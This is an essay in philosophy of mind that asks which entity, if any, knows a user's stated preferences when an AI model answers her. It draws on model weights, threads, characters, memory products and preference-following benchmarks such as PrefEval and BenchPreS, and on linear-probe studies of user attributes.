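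Automatic endorsement creates a different problem. Otto trusts his notebook because he wrote it. A note about the user may record her flatmate's complaint about jazz, and a transcript can contain a line from a short story. If the model endorses everything it finds, it is as uncritical as Quinn was about Kevin, and it might meet the condition for having a belief without knowing anything. Clark and Chalmers set out to explain belief, and their four conditions neither require a belief to be true nor rule out its being true by luck.

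The archived chat lacks the features that matter most. Even if the user pastes it into a new session, the model only then comes to believe what it was previously disposed to believe. So even if a user did tell the assistant something in March, and the company still stores the chat, the assistant may not know what she told it.

Clark and Chalmers also suggest that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might hold that customer's own beliefs about their favourite meals, if the customer trusts him and relies on him enough. A saved note about the user's tastes could similarly become part of her own memory. This is unlikely for her dislike of jazz, which she can hardly forget, but more plausible for the name of a wine she enjoyed two years ago and asks the assistant to recall. That would still leave open whether the note is also part of the model's memory, the product's, or neither's.

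### Memory in commercial assistants

Commercial memory features fall between notes that are always in the model's context and an archive that is never retrieved. The version of ChatGPT that Silva reconstructed relies on short saved notes. In April 2025, OpenAI extended the feature so that ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations that the user hadn't asked it to remember. Anthropic and Google introduced comparable features for Claude and Gemini later that year.

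How well such a feature meets Otto's conditions depends on how it finds the information. A few short notes fit easily into every context, but years of conversation usually don't, so the software has to summarise them or search for passages that seem relevant. Either method can miss the remark about jazz. Clark and Chalmers consider a woman called Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say she believes the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can recall the address, but they would be more reluctant to say so if recalling it were a struggle and she often failed. An assistant that retrieves the user's dislike of jazz for a question about concerts but not for one about New Orleans is in a similar position. So is one that searches old chats only when the user asks it to, since the user then has to remember that there is something to find.

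Other uses have no memory. These include temporary chats that neither read from the store nor add to it, and plain API access, unless the developer builds a store. A user could therefore ask the same model about New Orleans on the same day in her usual account, in a temporary chat and through an application a friend wrote, and get an evening without jazz only in her usual account.

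## Which entity would be the knower

While the user plans her evening in New Orleans, a man in another city asks the same assistant about the same trip. She has said she doesn't like jazz, and he has said he loves it. One model answers both, perhaps within the same second, and suggests a cooking class to her and a jazz club to him. It is hard to say what, if anything, knows each person's preferences.

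The two preferences don't contradict each other, and a human travel adviser could easily know both. He could also compare the two customers, or notice that he had mixed up their bookings. The model can't do either, because each customer's remark is only in the context of that customer's conversation. If the woman asked what the man likes, the model would have no information to base an answer on.

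A real contradiction arises if the two users talk about the same person. Suppose the man is her brother, and both want a present for their mother. She writes that their mother can't stand jazz, and he writes that their mother adores it. Anyone who believed them both would have contradictory beliefs and would normally notice. The model would suggest a cookbook to her and a jazz record to him.

### The model and the hardware

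Strictly speaking, the model is a design and a set of weights. Both are the same in the two conversations, so they can't explain the different answers. The weights provide the ability to use either preference once it is in the context. Whatever knows her preference must include something that differs between her conversation and his.

Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A model is an abstract object, a little like a recipe, and can exist without running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation. When it runs, its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires would describe it. The second reason matters most here, because finding out that someone dislikes jazz changes whoever finds out, and the model's weights are the same after she says so as before.

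A chip that runs the model is a concrete thing, and it does change when it processes her words. But providers spread the work over many machines. In an example from Chalmers, a server in New York handles one message, one in Texas handles the next, and one in California handles the third. The machine that processed her remark about jazz may therefore have no part in the answer about New Orleans. One chip also handles many conversations at once, so the machine that answers her may be answering her brother at the same time.

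The virtual instance avoids both problems because it is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of which machines do the computing. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines around the world maintain the cart, but people still consider it real, and a customer can put a book in it and find the book there an hour later. Each customer has a separate cart. Similarly, the user and her brother have separate virtual instances, so the contradictory claims about their mother belong to different believers.

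### Chalmers's threads

Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's five criteria for the entity a user talks to. It should actually process the user's messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

A virtual instance may not last for a whole conversation. Some products switch models partway through, for example by sending easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons first. The user sees one continuous chat, but if one model processed her remark about jazz and another answers her question about New Orleans, she has dealt with two virtual instances, and the first is no longer there when the second answers.

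Chalmers therefore prefers the thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes the definition, under which one instance succeeds another if it receives the earlier one's conversational history, including the latest message and reply. A thread is a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. Chalmers describes succession as roughly a relation of memory. On his view, the same thread took in her remark and answered her question, even though the model changed in between.

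Chalmers compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which employees undergo a procedure that keeps them from remembering home while at work, or work while at home. On the view that a person is a living body, each employee is one person, but on the view that memories and other psychological connections make a person, each may be two. Chalmers doesn't try to settle the question, but he leans toward the psychological view, for AI systems as well as for people.

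Suppose a colleague tells one of these employees at the office that she dislikes jazz. At home that evening, he has the same brain but no idea what she likes. We would naturally say that his work self knows and his home self doesn't, just as the thread in the user's conversation might know the user's taste while the thread in her brother's conversation doesn't. The comparison isn't exact, because the employee's brain must store both sets of memories somewhere, whereas the model's weights store neither conversation.

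Congdon agrees that the thread is the best of these options but doubts that it is much of an entity. In principle, software could alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet from one token to the next. He expects that the reply would still make sense, though he hasn't tried it. In the jazz case, both models would have the user's remark in their context, so an itinerary they wrote in alternation would probably leave jazz out. By Chalmers's definition, a single thread would have written it. Congdon thinks it is safer to say that each token results from the context and the weights of whichever model was used for it, because talk of a lasting thread may imply a continuity that isn't there.

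### Birch's illusion

The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025). He argues that no companion or assistant is present throughout a conversation, and calls the impression of one the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Ten exchanges may involve ten data centres, and only a record of the text connects them.

*What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes another writer's main analogy. British patients used to have one family doctor, and now often see a different one each time. In the analogy, a doctor says this needn't bother anyone, because he writes such detailed transcripts that his successor will count as the same person. His patients would reply that a transcript can't make the next doctor the same person.

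Even if a different entity handles each step of the user's conversation, each might still know that she dislikes jazz, because each receives the transcript. Similarly, a doctor who reads in the notes that a patient is allergic to penicillin knows about the allergy, even if they have never met. If Birch is right that the entity changes between steps, the user is wrong to think "it remembers what I told it", but she may be right to think "it knows what I like". Birch is mainly worried about people who believe that they have a conscious friend or partner.

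The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because two doctors differ in training, temperament and memories, while two runs of the same model have identical weights and respond to a given text in the same way, apart from random variation. Keeling and Street say the proper comparison is a second doctor with the same memories and dispositions as the first. Their comparison fits a change of server, but a change of model is more like an ordinary change of doctor.

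Birch also argues that the model's internal state at one step doesn't determine its state at the next, because software picks each token partly at random. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* answers with the case of a man who lists some things he might do, gives each a probability, and commits himself to whatever a random draw selects. If the draw selects a walk and he takes it, nobody thinks that a different man wrote the list. Chance alone doesn't break the connection between states, as long as the earlier state determined the options and their probabilities.

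### What passes from one step to the next

Beckmann and Butlin argue that the steps are joined by both the transcript and the internal states that the attention layers carry forward. They count 64,000 links in Llama 3 70B, which together carry about 8.2 million numbers for a single prediction, and they estimate that the largest current models are at least 20 times bigger.

The size of the figure doesn't refute Birch, since the same model can rebuild all of these numbers from the transcript. Whether later steps depend on what the model computed from the text earlier matters more. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

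Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model. They gave it a conversation in which the assistant had drifted into claiming to be conscious, then altered the stored internal states at the positions of the assistant's earlier replies by about 15% in one direction. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original states and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. The text was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, and it concerns how the model describes itself, not its understanding of a user's preferences. Still, it is direct evidence against the claim that text is the only link between the steps.

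Birch also points out that many current models use different sub-networks for different inputs. Beckmann and Butlin argue that this doesn't break the links, because every token passes through the same attention layers whichever sub-networks do the rest of the processing.

A switch to another model does break the links, because the new model starts again from the text. If the switch comes just after Claude has written "His hunger", the new model might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit", even though Claude was going to write "was like a starving rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, which is why they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

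For a stated preference, the disagreement makes little practical difference. "I don't like jazz" is in the transcript, and the second model will probably represent it much as the first did. An unstated preference is more easily lost. If the user has asked about early dinners and hotels on side streets, the first model may have inferred that she avoids noise, without writing this down. The second model has to infer this again and may not. Chalmers would have to say that the thread has forgotten something. Beckmann and Butlin can say that a different entity has read the transcript and missed something the first one understood.

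### The character

The user probably thinks she is talking to ChatGPT or Claude, a helpful assistant with a recognisable manner, rather than to a virtual instance or a thread. A model can play many characters, and training makes the assistant its default. Keeling and Street argue that such characters exist and have beliefs and desires, but take no position on whether they are conscious.

The argument is interpretationist. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If his brother joined him and they separately predicted what Wilson would do next, there would be no reason to expect them to agree, because the ball does nothing that could show either of them to be wrong. An assistant's replies can show that a user is wrong about it. If she expects it to leave out jazz and it recommends a jazz club, she and anyone else who reads the reply can learn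 that her idea of the assistant was mistaken.

A sceptic could answer that the mind belongs to whatever plays the character. When someone plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons & Dragons, the other players can predict the queen from what they know about the player, without supposing that the queen has a mind of her own. Keeling and Street accept this about the game but think that a language model differs from the player. They argue that it shows no unified psychology outside the conversations in which it plays an assistant, so there is no other mind playing the character. Their case depends heavily on early evidence for this.

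Keeling and Street argue that the character belongs to the conversation and can survive a switch of model. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn. The character lasts as long as the new model can carry on with the same beliefs and manner. A sudden "jailbreak", a prompt that makes the model drop its usual behaviour, may replace it with another character. The weights may contain other characters that no conversation has brought out, but Keeling and Street regard these as merely potential minds.

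The January 2026 version of their paper places part of the character's mind in the user's brain. The claim "it knows what I prefer" then seems too easy to satisfy, because the user is part of the knower and already knows their own preferences. A later version gives the user and the character separate minds, which suits the question better.

Beckmann and Butlin consider the possibility that the mechanisms that produce the assistant's character in a given model are a single mind, present in every conversation where that character appears. They compare this to the series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind at once. The copies don't know about each other, but each is recognisably the engineer.

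This brings back the difficulty about the brother and sister, because one mind would now believe both that their mother hates jazz and that she loves it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the mind's conversations are like branches, and that contradictory beliefs in separate branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind can usually recall what she used to think, while one branch can't recall another. We would still have to specify the conversation to say what this mind knows about the user.

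Another of their experiments raises a problem for the view that the knower is a character. In Qwen, the internal activity that marks the assistant's character while the model is replying seems to represent the user instead while the model processes her messages. The character would then be inactive when she says that she doesn't like jazz. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the character persists anyway, because the model is ready to return to it as soon as it replies.

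### The product and its notes

Each of these candidates faces a problem when the user returns the next day. A new session without notes has a new virtual instance and a new thread, and neither has received her remark. If the software inserts the note "User dislikes jazz", the new instance can come to know her taste by reading it. But the note doesn't make the instance a continuation of the old thread, because Chalmers's definition requires the conversational history, and a three-word note is much less than that. Birch's doctors fit this situation better than they fit a single conversation.

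The product as a whole, which includes the models, the software around them and the stored notes, lasts from one day to the next. It keeps each account's notes separate. People already describe organisations as knowing things. A hotel may know that one guest wants a quiet room and another wants to be near the bar, even if the receptionist who took the first booking has since left. If Otto's notebook can be part of what Otto believes, a store of notes might be part of what a product believes.

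A drawback of treating the product as the knower is that it is much less like a single mind. It may run several models with different habits, and its note about jazz may describe the taste of the user's flatmate. Natangelo lists five conditions for remaining the same interlocutor across gaps in time: memory suited to the situation, lasting goals, correction of its own errors, a stable style and meaning, and a consistent role. A saved note helps with the first but does little for the others.

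The table shows whether each candidate knows that she dislikes jazz, assuming that the candidate can have beliefs and that the replies take her remark into account.

| Candidate | Later in the same session | After a switch of model | New session, no note | New session with a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (the weights) | No | No | No | No |
| Hardware | Yes, but perhaps a different machine for each reply | Yes, but perhaps a different machine | No | Yes, for that reply |
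| Virtual instance | Yes | A new one does, from the transcript | No | A new one does, from the note |
| Thread | Yes | Yes, the same one | No | A new one does, from the note |
| Character in one conversation | Yes | Yes, if the new model keeps it up | No | A new one does, from the note |
| Character shared by all conversations with a model | Yes, in this branch | Another model's character does, from the transcript | Not in this branch | Yes, in this branch |
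| Product | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In an ordinary chat about New Orleans, the virtual instance and the thread coincide until the model changes or the session ends, and either can be the knower. After a change of model, the virtual instance is the better candidate, because the thread's continuity then depends entirely on text that any other model could read. If the user comes back a month later and says "it still knows I don't like jazz", that can be true only if "it" means the product.

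## Tests of recall and of use

A travel answer may leave out jazz for reasons unrelated to the user's remark. With the invented probabilities from the New Orleans example, about 96 in 100 replies avoid jazz at the crucial word if her remark is in the context, compared with about 60 in 100 if it isn't. One reply without jazz is therefore only 1.6 times as likely with the remark as without it. Ten separate replies without jazz would be about 110 times as likely, so repeating the test gives stronger evidence. But the model may still have guessed from her age that she wouldn't care for jazz, or its standard answer to questions like hers may not mention music.

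### Six controls

A tester can rule out such explanations by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

| Control | In the jazz case | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| No history | Ask about New Orleans without the remark | Whether a guess, a stereotype or the default answer would have fitted anyway |
| Reversed preference | Replace the remark with "I love jazz" | Sensitivity |
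| Rewording | "Jazz isn't really my thing" | Safety, and whether the model depends on particular words |
| Irrelevant preference | Add "I like window seats" | Whether only relevant preferences affect the answer |
| Change of mind | Add "I've come to love jazz" later on | Whether the model responds to new evidence |
| New session | Ask again the next day | Whether anything outlasts the conversation |

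The new session and the question without history are different tests only if the product has persistent memory.

Reversing the remark is an imperfect test of sensitivity because it shows whether the answer would change if the user said something different, not whether it would change if her taste were different. A model that relied on a polite untruth would therefore pass. Rewording the remark matters for safety because a model that recommends a jazz club when she writes "jazz isn't really my thing" could easily have been wrong when she wrote "I don't like jazz".

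A tester can also keep the user's remark about jazz and change the question to one where it is irrelevant. If she asks for help with an essay on the history of New Orleans, the essay should mention jazz whether or not she likes it. When testing a change of mind, it is best to try both orders, from disliking jazz to loving it and the reverse. A model that follows whatever the context mentions last would pass if she starts out disliking jazz and ends up loving it, but it would get her preference wrong if her final message quoted a friend's different opinion.

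A model can pass one control by luck, so some researchers require it to pass all of them. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) applied this rule to 40 false-belief tasks. Each task consisted of a scenario in which someone holds a false belief, three similar scenarios in which the belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight scenarios right, which would happen about once in 256 attempts if it guessed between two answers each time. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks.

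Strict scoring of this kind also shows how much results depend on the form of a question. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores for correctly answering every variant of a question about someone's beliefs. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, scored 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, and people score 87.5.

### PrefEval and the one-line reminder

Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. PrefEval pairs 1,000 preferences with questions on 20 everyday topics. Each preference comes in three forms, making 3,000 pairs. The user may state the preference in a sentence, reveal it by accepting or rejecting the assistant's suggestions, or mention it in passing during a conversation about something else. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of other people's conversations with chatbots between the preference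 and the question.

After ten turns of unrelated conversation, or about 3,000 tokens, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence before the question, reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preference. The table shows the share of replies that followed the preference on one topic, restaurants for travellers.

| Model | No reminder, 10 turns | No reminder, 300 turns | Reminder, 10 turns | Reminder, 300 turns |
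|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 14% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 91% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 2% | 45% | 2% |

The reminder indicated that there was a preference to consider but not what it was, so for Gemini at ten turns, the preference must have been recoverable from the context all along. Because attention doesn't use later tokens, a reminder that comes after the remark can't change how the model represents the remark, only how it uses that representation when it writes the answer.

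This is good evidence that the information was present but unused, and weaker evidence that the model already believed something about the user. The reminder may only have prompted the model to look the information up, as a person looks up a number in a telephone directory.

At 300 turns, the reminder did not help Gemini, so there is much less reason to say that it had the user's preference but failed to use it. The reminder still helped o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that comparing o1-preview with the other models may be unfair because it may use more computation.

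Another result suggests that some models failed to use preferences mainly because they weren't reminded to, rather than because they couldn't. The researchers had a small model, Mistral 7B, answer questions that came right after the preference, with a reminder to follow it. They then trained the model on its own replies for 80% of the topics. On the remaining topics, it followed preferences much better without any reminder, even in conversations longer than those in its training.

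Zhao and colleagues also tried versions of two of the controls. When they added preferences on unrelated topics, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the original preference more often. They suggest that several preferences together may lead the model to pay more attention to each. Adding a contradictory preference earlier in the conversation helped even more. The preference they tested always came after the contradictory one, so a model that simply followed the latest statement would have done just as well, and the result doesn't show that the model copes well with a change of mind.

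### Asking about a preference and acting on it

PrefEval has no direct questions about what the user likes, so a bad recommendation could mean that the model lost the preference or that it failed to use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) separated these possibilities by testing each preference twice. A Know question is directly about the preference, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" An Act question is a request that doesn't mention the preference but should be affected by it, such as one for a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. The two questions go into separate sessions so that neither can influence the answer to the other.

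They used 1,000 preferences, including health conditions and emotional concerns as well as tastes, from 50 invented users. Each preference appeared in the user's history in one of three ways:

- Explicit: the user says that she gets hay fever every spring.
- Incidental: she asks for help with an email that happens to mention her sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park.
- Inferential: she describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't make her sleepy, without mentioning an allergy.

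The rest of the history was about 60 other conversations with the same user. The researchers tested 16 systems. Four were models that received the entire history, about 30,000 tokens, in their context. The other twelve combined GPT-4o-mini with different kinds of software for storing or searching the history.

Another model, GPT-5, judged the answers. For the Act questions, it compared each reply with one the tested model had written without history, and passed the reply only if it took more account of the preference. This comparison builds the no-history control into the test, but makes the test stricter than a user would be. If the itinerary written without history already leaves out jazz, a model that recalls the user's dislike of jazz and produces the same itinerary fails.

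The researchers also asked the four models the Know questions without giving them any history. The models passed between 0.4% and 2.7% of the time. The rate was highest for emotional matters, where a standard sympathetic reply sometimes happened to be right. The answers could still have been easy to guess, since the correct answer to "Do I have pollen allergies?" may simply be yes, and a model that has read 30,000 tokens about someone might be more willing to guess.

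The 252 preferences that went against stereotypes about the user provide better evidence against guessing. If Claude 4.6 Sonnet had relied on stereotypes, it should have done badly on these. When users had stated such preferences explicitly, its replies reflected them 87% of the time, compared with 81% for preferences that fitted the stereotype.

When the user stated a preference explicitly, the best models answered almost every Know question correctly (99.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash, 99.3% for Claude and 99.0% for GPT-4o). Preferences mentioned incidentally were the hardest to recall. Gemini recalled 56% of them, compared with 81% of the preferences it had to infer, perhaps because the whole conversation is about the relevant subject in the inferential version.

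### The utilisation rate

To compare recall with action, Feng, Ma and Chersoni calculate a utilisation rate. This is the share of preferences that a system both recalls and acts on, out of all those it recalls:

utilisation rate = recalled and acted on / (recalled and acted on + recalled but not acted on)

Suppose an assistant produces these results for 100 preferences:

| | Acted on | Not acted on | Total |
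|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Not recalled | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model recalls 75 of 100 preferences and acts on 50, including 45 of those it recalled. Its utilisation rate, the share of recalled preferences it acts on, is therefore 45/75, or 60%. Dividing 50 by 75 would give 67%, which is too high because it includes five preferences the model acted on but hadn't recalled.

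Those five cases matter to whether the model knows what the user prefers. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini recalled only 9.1% of incidental preferences, but 14.4% of its replies passed the Act test. Some of these passes may be due to chance or a lenient judge. In others, the history may have influenced the reply even though the model couldn't state the preference when asked. Similarly, Ryle's skater keeps to the edge of the pond, which shows that he doubts the ice.

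Even the best system, Claude, acted on only about two thirds of what it recalled, averaged over the three ways of expressing a preference. The rate varied widely with how the preference was expressed, and was 78% to 88% for explicitly stated tastes and health conditions. GPT-4o recalled all the explicitly stated health conditions but acted on only 18.5% of them.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni report that health conditions had the lowest utilisation rates in all systems, and warn that failures there do the most harm. Their figures support the claim about rates for the weaker models but contradict it for the two best. Claude's average rate was 71% for health and 57% for tastes with no link to a stereotype, and Gemini showed the same pattern.

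With the whole history in its context, GPT-4o-mini had an average utilisation rate of 16.3%. The rate rose to 54.6%, close to Gemini's 57.0%, with Mem0, a program that extracts short facts from each conversation and later retrieves those that seem relevant. The model's weights were the same, so the improvement came from what Mem0 put into the context. A few short notes are apparently easier to act on than 30,000 tokens of conversation that contain the same facts. However, GPT-4o-mini's two rates cover different sets of preferences, because the system also recalled more preferences with Mem0.

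### Where recalled preferences get lost

Even with Mem0, the system recalled a preference but didn't act on it in 722 cases. To find out why, the researchers repeated the Act questions and gave GPT-4o-mini either the original conversation containing the preference or a plain statement of it, such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

In 30.7% of the cases, the original conversation was enough to correct the reply, so the researchers attribute the error to Mem0's failure to retrieve it. In 53.0%, the model needed the plain statement, which they count as a failure of comprehension. In the remaining 16.2%, about 117 cases, the model had the plain statement in its context and still didn't act on it.

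The retrieval failures are weak evidence of whether the model uses what it knows. Mem0 can find a note about hay fever when the user asks about allergies but miss it when she asks about a picnic, because the picnic question shares fewer words or ideas with the note. The model planning the picnic then never receives the note, even though the product has stored it.

"Comprehension" may also be the wrong word for some of the other failures. A third of the failures with explicit preferences fell into this group, even though the user had made the preference the main point of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have misunderstood all of these. Placing a bare sentence about an allergy next to a request for a picnic also signals that the allergy matters, so the sentence may work partly as a reminder.

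The 117 remaining cases are the clearest examples of a model failing to use information in its context. They all involve GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model from 2024, and there is no equivalent analysis for Claude or Gemini.

### Preferences applied where they don't belong

A system could get a high utilisation rate by using everything it has about the user in every reply. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested for this mistake with RPEval in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* In their main example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that recommends fast dance tracks has remembered her taste correctly but misunderstood her request.

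The models had to classify each pair of a preference and a request by whether the preference should determine the answer, merely contribute to it, or play no part. When it should play no part, people were right 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was right 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the models were instructed to consider whether the preference applied. When the preference should determine the answer, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time.

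Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results with a single preference don't support this, since the smallest model did worst. With several irrelevant preferences at once, GPT-5 did worst, judging 26% of them correctly, compared with 45% for Qwen. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) stored five writing preferences for each of ten invented users, such as a humorous tone, emojis or the nickname "Rambo". They then asked ten models to write formal letters to recipients such as tax officials and banks. Some preferences, such as bold formatting, could suit such a letter, but jokes did not. All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so none of their mistakes came from a failure of recall.

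The researchers measured how often models applied preferences that belonged in the letter and how often they applied those that didn't. For example, one model opened a loan request to a bank with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the appropriate preferences and 41% of the inappropriate ones. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% and 86%, so it made almost no distinction between them.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that apply everywhere. That describes Gemini's letters well, but GPT-5.2 was more than twice as likely to apply a preference where it belonged as where it didn't. When the researchers told Gemini to use only the preferences that suited the task, its rate of inappropriate use fell from 86% to 13%, while its rate of appropriate use fell only from 89% to 85%. It then distinguished between the two better than the three other leading models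 given the same instruction. As with the reminder in PrefEval, a general instruction got the model to use an ability it already had.

These preferences concerned style in formal letters, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed. A note that says a user "prefers a humorous tone" is also ambiguous. It might describe how she wants the assistant to talk to her or how she wants her own letters to sound, so a model that misreads the note can apply the preference in the wrong place. Similarly, a model should not suggest an evening in a jazz club to a user who dislikes jazz, but it can still suggest a jazz record for her brother, who loves it. A model that won't suggest the record has either misunderstood what she dislikes or failed to consider who the record is for.

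### What a user believes and what is true

A model that knows a user's preferences should also be able to distinguish her beliefs from its own. For example, she may want an early dinner because she wrongly believes that the French Quarter closes at six. A good assistant would recognise that she believes this and correct her.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, developed a test of this ability called KaBLE. In one task, the user writes "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks the model whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the published results for 24 models. Models from May 2024 or later were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in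 "Mary believes that", the difference was only 1.6%. The models often corrected the user instead of answering the question.

The small difference for Mary suggests that the models could represent a false belief. Something about the first-person question seems to have led them to answer a different one. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) examined this with ten openly available models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones after "I vaguely remember that", and 28 points higher after "I believe that". After "I seriously doubt that", accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims than for false ones.

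They then added instructions about checking facts. For "I believe" and three similar expressions, the models acknowledged false beliefs 48.3% of the time without an instruction, 80.7% when told not to check the claim, and 37.2% when told to check it. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with fact-checking. That confusion explains most of the failures, though about one answer in five was still wrong when checking was forbidden. They didn't test the leading commercial models.

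The question is also odd, because a person who has just said that she believes something rarely asks whether she believes it. A human listener might also assume that she wants to know whether she is right. This confusion should be less common when she says she dislikes jazz, because general knowledge can't show that she is wrong about her own taste. Both studies used claims that were clearly true or false, so they don't show how often models override a user's stated preference.

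### Whether unused knowledge is knowledge

If GPT-4o can say that a user has a health condition but takes it into account in fewer than one reply in five, a dispositionalist has good reason to deny that it knows about the condition, since answering a direct question is only one of the many tendencies that make up a belief. A teacher might reasonably doubt that a student knows what a theorem means if he can recite it but never uses it where it applies. The best models that Smolin and Wilder tested came closer to the dispositionalist's standard, because a single degree of belief predicted their answers in many formats.

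But people often fail to apply what they know. Suppose a woman orders ham sandwiches for everyone at a meeting, including a colleague she knows is a vegetarian. When he looks at his plate, she is embarrassed and says that she knew but didn't think of it. He will probably believe her, because she saw her mistake without being told again that he is a vegetarian. If she had never known, his look would have puzzled her.

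Ryle's distinction between knowing as a capacity and believing as a tendency also allows for unused knowledge. People can have a capacity without exercising it, as when a good driver misses a turning. If a model hardly ever acts on a user's preference, there is therefore more reason to doubt that it believes the user has that preference than to doubt that it knows this. Anyone who thinks that knowledge requires belief has to reject the possibility that the model knows without believing.

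A model may also fail to act on a user's preference because of its aims rather than its beliefs. An assistant that believes the user dislikes jazz will still list jazz clubs if its aim is to list the most popular attractions in New Orleans. The reminder in PrefEval and the instructions in BenchPreS and in Nguyen and Salim's experiment may have changed the models' aims without changing their beliefs.

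Someone who believes the model knows the user's preferences could explain away every failure by supposing that the model had a different aim. Testers can limit this by telling the model in every condition to suit the user's preferences where they are relevant, without saying what those preferences are. If the failure then disappears, as it mostly did for Gemini 1.5 Pro at ten turns, it is reasonable to compare the model with the woman who ordered the sandwiches. If it remains, as it did at 300 turns, the model is more like someone who has forgotten what the user said or never took it in.

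How much a failure matters also depends on what someone wants from the model. If a user has said explicitly that she dislikes jazz, and her sister asks GPT-4o whether she likes it, the model will almost certainly answer correctly. By Craig's standard of a good informant, the model knows her preference, even if the sister would be unwise to rely on it to apply that preference when planning the user's birthday.

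## Looking for the preference inside the model

Suppose two travel assistants give identical answers to a user who has complained about jazz. Assistant A infers from the complaint that she dislikes jazz, and uses that conclusion whenever it is relevant. Assistant B has a separate rule for each kind of request. One rule removes jazz clubs from itineraries if the transcript contains a complaint about jazz, and another filters restaurants in the same way. A representationalist would still say that only A believes she dislikes jazz, because only A has a single internal state that guides all its answers.

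Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. When GPT-4o recalled a user's health condition but didn't act on it, researchers couldn't tell from its replies whether the information was missing from the calculation at that point or was present without affecting the result. To find out, they have to examine the model's activations. They also need to do this to check Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief-like state, which concern the model's internal workings.

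### Training a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. To train one for jazz, researchers would collect many conversations and label each by whether the user dislikes jazz. They would run the model on them and record its vector h at a chosen layer and position in the text. The probe turns this vector into a probability:

P(dislikes jazz | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

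Here w is a list of numbers the same length as h, b is a single number, and w·h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, but doesn't change the language model's weights. The researchers then test the probe on conversations it wasn't trained on.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −0.5, then w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5, or 2, and the probability is about 0.88.

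In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available model, to read four attributes of the user: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They found no suitable real conversations with these labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write some. One prompt asked for a chat with a male user that reflected his gender. The researchers then appended a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained the probe on the vector at that sentence's last token.

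The probes' accuracy on new conversations ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the model has an internal "user model". Accuracy generally rose from earlier to later layers, which suggested to them that the probes weren't simply picking up the wording.

### What the wording gives away

A conversation that a program wrote to reflect a user's gender is likely to be full of clues to it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well such clues predict users' attributes by training classifiers on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without a language model. The classifiers predicted the four attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, and the probes' scores for all four were within the margin of error of theirs. Using only the users' turns, the classifiers reached 91% to 98%.

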